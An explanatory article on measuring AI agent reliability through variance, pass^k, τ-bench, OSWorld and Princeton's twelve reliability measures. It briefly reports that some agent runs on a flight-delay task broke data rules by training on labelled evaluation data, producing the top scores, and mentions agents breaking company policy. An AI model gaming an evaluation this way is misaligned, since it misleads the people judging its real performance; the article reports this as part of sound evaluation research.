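# Evaluating AI systems on variability, extremes and timing rather than average scores

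## What an average score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called tasks, that evaluators use to measure what an AI system can do. Each attempt at a task is called a run. Most commonly, the system gets one run per task, a program or a human grader marks that run as a success or a failure, and the developer publishes the mean score, which is the percentage of tasks the system solved. Systems that predict quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, get an average error instead.

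An average describes the middle of a set of results. Variance measures their spread as the average squared distance from the mean. A quantile is the value below which a given share of results falls, so 90% of results lie below the 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile. The tail is the rare, extreme end of the distribution, which contains the largest errors and worst outcomes. If one weather model is wrong by 1.2 degrees every day, and another is wrong by 1 degree on 99 days and by 21 degrees on the hundredth, both have a mean error of 1.2 degrees. The second model even has the lower 90th percentile, so an evaluator has to look at the worst 1% of its days to find the 21-degree error, which could have hurt somebody.

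### Two agents with the same score

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, usually with software tools. Suppose evaluators give two agents the same ten tasks. Agent A has an 80% chance of solving each task. Agent B always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. Over many runs, both agents solve an average of 80% of the tasks.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a result with success probability p is p × (1 − p). For both agents that gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total has two parts, which always add up to it:

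total variance = between-task variance + within-task variance

Within-task variance measures how much results differ between runs of the same task, and between-task variance measures how much success rates differ from one task to another. Agent A's total variance of 0.16 is all within-task, because its success rate is the same on every task. Agent B's 0.16 is all between-task, because it gets the same result each time it runs a given task.

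A user can plan around B because it fails the same two tasks every time. After one trial, the user can give those two to a person and leave the other eight to B unattended. No task is safe to leave to A unattended, because A has a 20% chance of failing any task, even one it has completed before. A has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of completing all ten tasks without an error, and a 51% chance of succeeding on all three attempts at the same task (evaluators call this measure pass^k, here with k = 3).

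A has one advantage over B when the result is easy to check, for example because a programmer has automatic tests. The user can then run A again if it fails, and three attempts yield at least one success 99.2% of the time, whereas B will fail its two tasks however often it tries. Within-task variance is therefore a problem mainly when nobody can tell a good run from a bad one before acting on it.

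Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. Three runs of one task prove little about either model, but they show how much a published score can depend on which run the evaluator reports.

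### Why the same input gives different answers

Agent A may seem odd for software, since most programs return the same output for the same input. Language models usually don't, and one reason is how they produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one.

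Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw changes every probability after it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how such a difference affects an agent. A different word leads to a different search query or tool call, the tool returns a different result, and the agent continues from that result. The paper also lists causes of variation other than sampling. Databases and web pages change between runs, connections time out, and the software around the model may retrieve different documents. Fixing the random seed, the number that makes a sequence of draws repeatable, doesn't prevent any of these.

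Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared two runs of one model on a small change to the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

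Both runs were at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, so the remaining source of variation is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a long sum can come out slightly differently when the order of addition changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the variation in the ordinary running of a model to traffic on the server. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the fast arithmetic routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes. For ordinary running, the article rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip's many processor cores may finish in a different order each time. The lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different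 texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

Rounding can have a large effect on scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for one small model that writes out long chains of reasoning. That spread vanished when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 9 points are an extreme case, since the spread on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, stayed below 2 points for all four models even at 16 bits. Rounding matters where two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports significant variation for token probabilities between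 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1.

Engineers can remove this part of the variation, but doing so slows the system down. When Thinking Machines Lab made its routines add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later version for a widely used serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

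Giving the same answer every time doesn't make the answer better, though. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns evaluators against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. His example is a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In effect, this turns an agent like A into one like B. Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero, while another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings.

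### What extra runs buy

Since runs differ, an obvious remedy is to do more of them. How much this helps depends on where the variance lies. The standard error of a score measures how far it would typically move if the evaluators repeated the test with fresh tasks and fresh runs, and it is the square root of the variance of the mean. With T tasks and K runs of each:

variance of the mean = between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × K)

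The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population and that the runs are independent. Because K appears only in the second term, extra runs shrink the within-task part but don't change the between-task part. The table applies the formula to an agent like A, an agent like B, and a third case from Miller in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a between-task variance of 1/12 and a within-task variance of 1/6.

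| Design | Agent like A | Agent like B | Evenly spread success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

*Standard error of the mean score, in percentage points.*

The second and fourth rows use the same number of runs, and new tasks do at least as well as repeats in every column. Repeats don't help at all for B, because the open question is whether these hundred tasks resemble the ones it will meet later, and repeating them can't answer that. If only these hundred tasks matter, the first term of the formula can be dropped, and B's score is exact after a single run.

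In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. About 80% of problems ended in five passes or five failures. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true score) by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model in the pooled analysis. Treating every run as a separate task, a common shortcut, gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

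Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives nearly the opposite advice, finding that within-task variance is typically the larger part and that averaging over runs helps a lot. The two results are compatible because Wang compares models in pairs on the same questions, which cancels out whatever makes a question hard for both models and so removes much of the between-task variance. In one comparison of two training runs of the same model, averaging 36 predictions per question would have let the evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large as without averaging. The balance also depends on temperature. On a test of code understanding, Wang found that between-task variance dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-task variance at 0.8, with about the same total. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3. Evaluators should therefore repeat runs and compare question by question to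 learn whether a new version beats an old one, but mostly collect more tasks to learn how one system will do on unseen work.

Evaluating agents often takes far more repeats than developers report. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst of a configuration's ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical spread they found, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes per agent, and a 1-point gain takes about 36. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents they tested, falls roughly midway between A and B. It averaged 34.4% in one setup, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, which implies that about 0.11 of its total variance of 0.23 was within-task variance, the kind A has.

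A team that wants an agent for one particular job has T = 1, so it can average only over runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of agent software and language model improve a program that predicts late flights, 52 times each under fixed settings. They scored each delivered program by its chance of ranking a late flight above a punctual one. The median pairing varied more from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.0107) than the six averages differed from one another (a spread of 0.0095). Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Yet keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules reliably delivered a better program, which is the same advantage that agent A has.

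Repeating an evaluation also cannot correct for the evaluator's choices, such as temperature and scoring method. These are the same in every run, so their effect does not average out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends averaging results over several designs or reporting how much the result changes with the design.

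### Repetition, rare cases and timing

A user may need to know whether a result repeats, how bad the rare case is, and whether the response comes at the right moment. Each needs a different test, and a good result on one is no evidence about the others. For example, Agent B is perfectly repeatable, but one of its two failures might be that it deletes a customer's records every time.

Rare cases can have little effect on a mean. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs broke the data rules, for example by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed them, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695, but the spread between the six averages hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the averages would have had no reason to inspect those ten runs. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall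 reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

Timing is lost before scores are averaged, when the grader looks only at the final result. A correct answer scores 1 whether it took two seconds or two hours. A flood warning for the right river also scores 1 after the streets have flooded, if the scoring rule checks only that both a warning and a flood occurred. Adding runs or tasks will not reveal this kind of failure. The evaluator has to record when each output arrives and set a deadline in advance.

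### The case for averages

The mean is still a useful statistic. One run per task is enough for an unbiased estimate, and scores are easy to compare between systems tested on the same tasks. The error is also predictable. Wang found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models is close to the square root of p × (1 − p) / T, where p is the accuracy of one of them and T is the number of tasks. A reader who knows only the score and the number of tasks can therefore judge whether a published gain is likely to be real. With 500 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a one-point gain is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

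The mean is the right measure for some uses. A company that sorts a million photographs, where each mistake costs a few cents, cares about the total number of mistakes, which it can calculate from the mean error rate.

Estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes far more runs than estimating an average score. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs lowers the mean by 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and 500 runs will miss it entirely about 61% of the time. A leaderboard based on the worst observed case would therefore mostly rank systems by luck. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, and about 100,000 to estimate its rate to within roughly 10% of the true value. By comparison, 500 runs are enough to estimate an 80% success rate with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

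*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the reliability study, recommends that developers publish reliability figures alongside accuracy. For repeatability, at least, this takes only modest extra work. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per task gave a usable estimate of how the variance on their benchmark divides into its two parts. A single run per task cannot separate those parts, however many tasks there are.

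## τ-bench: repeating the same customer-service task

τ-bench is a benchmark for AI agents that deal with customers on a company's behalf. Researchers at Sierra, which builds such agents, published it in June 2024. The Greek letter tau stands for tool, agent and user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, objected that existing benchmarks tested neither conversation with a user nor obedience to a company's rules. They also wanted to know whether an agent that solves a task once will solve it again, so they ran each task several times and introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed.

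### How a task works

The original benchmark has two domains, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database of customers and their orders or bookings, software tools for reading and changing that database, and a written policy. For example, the airline's policy forbids some cancellations and allows compensation certificates only under certain conditions.

A second language model plays the customer. It receives a short description of who the customer is and what they want, such as an earlier flight, and reveals this as the conversation goes on. The agent cannot see the description, so it has to find out what the customer wants, check whether the policy allows it, and make the right changes with its tools.

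When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state, written in advance. In some tasks the agent must also have told the customer a particular fact, such as the amount of a refund. The wording and the order of the steps don't affect the result, so nobody has to read the conversation, and repeating a task takes only computing time.

Grading by the final state of the database misses some failures. An agent that skips the identity check and then changes the right booking leaves the database in the same state as an agent that does the check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model check the full record of each τ-bench conversation for broken rules.

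Every run of a task starts from the same database and customer description, but the conversations differ. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so two runs are like conversations with two customers who have the same problem but explain it in different words.

### Two ways to count repeated runs

If an agent solves a task with probability p, then k independent runs all succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging these over all tasks gives pass^k and pass@k. For k = 1, both equal the mean score. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, as the two agents from the previous section show.

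| | Agent A (80% on every task) | Agent B (always solves 8 of 10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

Pass^k raises each task's success rate to the power k and then averages the results across tasks. Raising B's mean score of 0.80 to the fifth power instead would give 0.33, the same as for A, although B never fails on eight of its tasks. For an agent with mean score m, pass^k can be anywhere from m^k, if all tasks are equally hard for it, as they are for A, up to m, if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, as B does. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share that it can solve at all.

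In practice the evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n runs succeeded. The obvious estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. For a task with p = 0.5, two runs and k = 2, the true value is 0.25. The evaluator sees zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the corresponding estimates are 0, 0.25 and 1. The estimate therefore averages 0.375. The excess comes from the case with one success, where the formula gives 0.25 although the agent did not succeed twice.

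Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting groups of runs. The n runs contain C(n,k) different groups of k runs, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these groups, C(c,k) consist only of successes. The estimate for one task is the share of all-success groups:

estimate of p^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Each group contains k independent runs, so the probability that they all succeed is p^k. The average over groups has the same expected value even though the groups overlap, so the estimate is unbiased. Averaging the estimate over the tasks gives pass^k. In the example with two runs, the estimate is 1 when both succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.25.

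Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass^4. There are C(8,4) = 70 groups of four runs, and C(6,4) = 15 of them contain no failure, so the estimate is 15/70 = 0.21. Simply raising the success rate to the fourth power gives 0.75^4 = 0.32, which is about 50% higher. The first estimate is lower because no run can appear twice in a group. The first run drawn is a success with probability 6/8. If each run drawn so far was a success, the probabilities for the next three are 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, and the product of all four is 0.21.

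To estimate pass@k, the evaluator subtracts from 1 the share of groups of k runs that contain only failures, which gives 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). If two of eight runs fail, every group of four contains a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1. For the same eight runs, the estimate of pass^4, the chance that all four runs succeed, is 0.21.

### Scores since 2024

In the original tests, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

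A copy of the project's results page, SD170's *τ-bench* on GitHub, lists airline figures for models from later that year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a pass^1 of 46.0%, a pass^2 of 32.6% and a pass^4 of 22.5%. GPT-4o had 42.0%, 27.3% and 20.0%. The 2.5-point gap at pass^4 is little more than one of the 50 tasks, which is too small to show which model was more reliable. Both models' scores fell by about half when they had to succeed four times instead of once.

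The same numbers can be used to split the variance. Within-task variance is the average of p × (1 − p), which equals pass^1 − pass^2, and between-task variance is pass^2 minus the square of pass^1. Within-task variance was 0.134 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.147 for GPT-4o, while between-task variance was 0.114 and 0.097. For both models, more than half of the total variance therefore came from different outcomes on repeated runs of the same task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass^4 would have been only 4.5% if all 50 tasks had been equally hard for it, and 46% if it had behaved like Agent B.

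Sierra has since released two successors. Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. In the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, only the agent can use tools. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training such agents, τ²-bench adds a telecoms domain in which the customer has tools too, as in a technical-support call where both sides have to act. τ³-bench adds spoken conversations, tasks that require looking things up in documents, and outside users' corrections to faulty tasks.

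Average scores have risen a good deal. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a list updated in August 2026, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first on the shop tasks with 91.9%. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Airline* shows a best score of 76.5%, from Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, and an average of 58.8% over 20 models. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench*, which covers τ³-bench, listed only four models in June 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the best score, 72.9%, and the models' developers reported all four scores.

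Lists of τ-bench scores collect results from tests with different set-ups, so they are a poor guide to which model is better. In April 2026, Steel.dev's list had Step-3.5-Flash on top with 88.2% and GLM-5 at 63.2%, but the GLM-5 score came from a test in which GPT-5.2 played the customer. Steel.dev warns that the prompt, the tool descriptions, the model playing the customer and the number of runs can change the result.

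The lists also give only one score per model, although the benchmark was designed to measure repeatability. A model that scores 91.9% could have a pass^8 of 51% or 92%, and a company that wants to use it for customer service can't tell which without results from repeated runs.

### The simulated customer varies too

Each τ-bench run uses two language models, the agent being tested and another that simulates the customer. If the simulated customer omits a detail or asks for something else, the agent may fail because of that error, and pass^k still counts the failure against the agent.

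Yao and colleagues checked 40 failed conversations and traced four of the failures to the customer's instructions. If the customer's side stayed the same, that share would grow as agents improved. For an agent that fails 40% of its runs, a tenth of the failures is 4% of all runs, which would be half the failures of an agent that fails only 8%.

One reply is that real customers vary too, often more than a language model does. An agent that rebooks a flight for one phrasing of a request but not for another is unreliable in the sense that matters to an airline. On this view, pass^k in τ-bench correctly measures the agent together with its customers. Every agent in a given test also faces the same simulated customer, so comparisons within a test remain reasonably fair, though comparisons between lists that use different customer models do not.

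That defence is good enough for ranking agents, but it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the agent. Evaluators can investigate this by repeating tasks that have no customer. Replaying a recorded customer wouldn't work, because the recorded answer no longer fits once the agent asks a different question.

### Computer tasks without a customer

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) did this with OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates an ordinary computer. The agent receives a fixed written instruction, sees the screen through screenshots, and acts by clicking and typing. An evaluation script then checks the result.

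A strong agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in a software framework called Agent S3, first attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10), so it failed about 22% every time and got different results on the remaining 42%. An agent can therefore be very unstable even without a simulated customer.

To find the causes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times per condition. They compared the conditions task by task, with two statistical tests. McNemar's test looks only at tasks whose status changed. If b tasks went from "not always solved" to "always solved", and c tasks went the other way, the test statistic is

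(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 improvements and 10 regressions it is 10, which is strong evidence. With 120 improvements and 100 regressions, the net gain is still 20 tasks but the statistic is only 1.8, so chance could easily explain it. This correction is necessary because three runs are few. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time is "always solved" in about half of all sets of three runs, so many tasks change status even when nothing else does.

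The Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead uses the number of successes per task. It ranks the tasks by how much that number changed, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. It can detect an improvement from one success in three attempts to two, which McNemar's test ignores.

The researchers first tested whether randomness in the models caused the inconsistency. They set the temperature of three smaller open models to zero and used arithmetic that doesn't depend on server load, the remedy that Thinking Machines Lab had proposed. The share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three changes were significant. Even without this randomness, every model's pass^3 was clearly below its average success rate. Making the models follow one fixed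 plan in every run didn't close the gap either.

Part of the remaining variation comes from what the computer displays. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made irrelevant cosmetic changes to the screen, the pass^3 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped by 5.5 points. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not significant. A model that always gives the same answer to the same screenshot can still fail if the screenshot changes slightly.

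Unclear instructions mattered more, because many tasks allow several reasonable readings while the evaluation script accepts only one. An agent that picks a different reading each time passes some runs and fails others. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the script would check. In a separate experiment, they kept the original instructions and let the agent retry up to five times after a failure. In one version, the agent was told only that it had failed. In the other, a simulated user explained what was wrong.

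| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs, refined once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Retries, with an explanation | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

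*pass^3 on OSWorld, in percent, from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.*

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, slightly more than up to five retries without an explanation. For Kimi K2.5, the rise in pass^3 was not significant under McNemar's test, but the number of successes per task did rise significantly. The clearer instructions came from the evaluation script, and the retries depended on knowing the correct result. An agent at work has neither the script nor the correct result, so the last four rows show what agents could achieve with good information. An office that installs the same agent should expect results closer to those in the first two rows.

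The third possible cause was the agent's choice of strategy. Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers extracted a plan from earlier successes and failures on a task, gave it to the agent for the next runs, and then refined it once more. This helped GPT-5 considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got significantly worse with the first plan and recovered most of the loss with the refined one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code, and that the system producing the feedback couldn't detect what the code had changed.

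Together, the experiments suggest that a low pass^k is not caused by the agent alone. Some of the variation on OSWorld came from the task descriptions, and this problem is worse on τ-bench.

### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton report this finding and use only the other 26 tasks for their main results. Their online dashboard has one *Benchmark* page for the full set and another for the clean tasks, and the clean-task page lists the kinds of error. Some answer keys name the wrong passenger, and others require the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, and some tasks ask for actions on dates that have already passed.

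If an agent always failed the 24 faulty tasks, its pass^k could not exceed 26/50, or 52%, for any k, even if it solved every other task in every run. Such errors would lower pass^k by the same factor at every k, so they can't explain why the score falls as k rises. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed all 24 in every run, its pass^1 and pass^4 on the sound tasks would both have been almost twice the published figures, and pass^4 would still have been about half of pass^1.

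But agents sometimes pass the faulty tasks. *TAU-bench Airline*, an older Princeton leaderboard with one run per agent on all 50 tasks, has two agents at 56%. On the dashboard, the highest accuracy on the full set is 58.8% over five runs of each task, or 147 successes in 250 runs. The sound tasks can account for at most 130 of those successes, so at least 17 came from faulty tasks. An agent may guess the intended reading of an ambiguous request, or break the policy in the same way a wrong answer key requires. When this happens in some runs and not in others, the faulty task produces variation, and pass^k falls faster than the agent's actual consistency warrants.

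Rabanser and colleagues found that every agent had higher accuracy on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set, and nearly all scored higher on safety and predictability. The largest gain in reliability was in calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its success. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve.

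Averaged over the 13 agents on each page of the dashboard, accuracy is 44% on the full set and 62% on the clean tasks, and the calibration score rises from 0.54 to 0.68. Outcome consistency is 0.52 on both. That score is 1 for a task that always ends the same way, whether in success or in failure, so a task that no agent can pass counts as perfectly consistent, but as a complete failure in pass^k. A faulty answer key can therefore make the same agent look less reliable on pass^k and more reliable on outcome consistency.

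Dropping the faulty tasks makes the score less precise, because only 26 tasks remain and each is worth almost 4 percentage points. For an agent like B, with a score of 80%, the standard error grows from 5.7 to 7.8 points. Repairing the tasks, as contributors to τ³-bench have begun to do, avoids this increase.

### When one success is enough

OpenAI researchers used pass@k in 2021 to score models that write computer programs, and it is the better measure for that purpose. Yao and colleagues distinguish work where someone can check the results and pick the best attempt from work, such as customer service, where every attempt has to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues add the example of brainstorming, where a tool that produces the same ideas every time is little use.

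An agent with a high pass@k can succeed repeatedly if a reliable check identifies which attempts worked. With such a check and three attempts at each task, Agent A completes five tasks in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 33% when it has only one attempt at each. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, as when a program fails its tests and can be deleted. A refund paid to the wrong customer is hard to get back. To check every booking automatically, an airline would also need to know already what the agent was supposed to do.

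If every customer calls once, neither measure is needed to predict how many of them the agent will fail, because the mean score is enough. The mean doesn't predict which customers those will be, and with an agent like A, the failures fall on customers at random. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies the identical request in the other two. They point out that a company that treats equal customers so differently risks its reputation and possibly a lawsuit, even if its average is good.

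## The Princeton reliability tests: fifteen models on twelve measures

Pass^k measures whether an agent succeeds every time under the same conditions, but an agent that does can still fail when a customer rewords a request, or express great confidence in a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring requirements. A system should behave the same way each time (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), fail in ways its users can foresee (predictability), and do limited harm when it fails (safety). They turned these into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

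### How the tests worked

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have sound answer keys. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that have short factual answers and require browsing the web, reading files or running code. On each benchmark, every model used the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models, which don't let users set it. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

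- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. "Most recent census data available" might become "latest census pls".
- **Formats.** Tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or used different names for the same data fields.
- **Faults.** With a probability of 0.2, a tool call ran into a simulated timeout, server error or similar failure.

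After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules. All twelve measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| *Consistency:* outcome | (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over tasks |
| Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
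| Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| *Robustness:* faults, formats, wording (three measures) | Accuracy under the changed condition divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| *Predictability:* calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
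| Discrimination | Share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| *Safety:* compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that have one |

The consistency score is the average of outcome, path (the mean of mix and order) and resources. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability; it excludes safety.

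### Outcome consistency depends on the number of runs

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a yes/no result, p × (1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

With its 80% chance on every task, Agent A from the first section scores 0.36, while Agent B scores 1.

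An evaluator knows only the success rate in the runs, and with few runs this makes agents look too consistent. Consider an agent whose result on every task is a coin flip, so that its true consistency is 0. In five runs, it gets five identical results with probability 2/32, which scores 1. It gets a four-to-one split with probability 10/32, which scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split with probability 20/32, which scores 0.04. The average is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. For an agent with true consistency C and K runs per task, the expected score is

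C + (1 − C)/K

The coin-flip agent would score 0.5 after two runs and 0.02 after fifty, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

With five runs, subtracting 0.2 from the score and dividing by 0.8 removes this bias. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. Based on the corrected scores, two runs of the same task would end differently about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

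An early preprint used a faulty formula. It divided the variance by the largest value possible for a task with the observed success rate, but its estimate of the variance was K/(K − 1) times the variance across the runs. The ratio exceeded 1 whenever the runs disagreed, so the score was negative and the program set it to zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs on every task scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

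### Two years of small gains

Accuracy on the dashboard, averaged over both benchmarks, ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Readers can compare models within two families on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 11 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came out 13 months after Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Reduction in failures | Reduction in reliability shortfall |
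|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini Flash, GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 61% | 38% |
| Gemini Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 37% | 26% |
| Gemini Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 | 53% | 50% |

*The last two columns show how much of the distance to a perfect score each newer model closed.*

Reliability scores start high, so they have less room to rise than accuracy. The last two columns adjust for this, and reliability still lags accuracy in every row, though only slightly for Gemini Flash on τ-bench. "Small gains" fairly describes the GAIA results but understates those on τ-bench.

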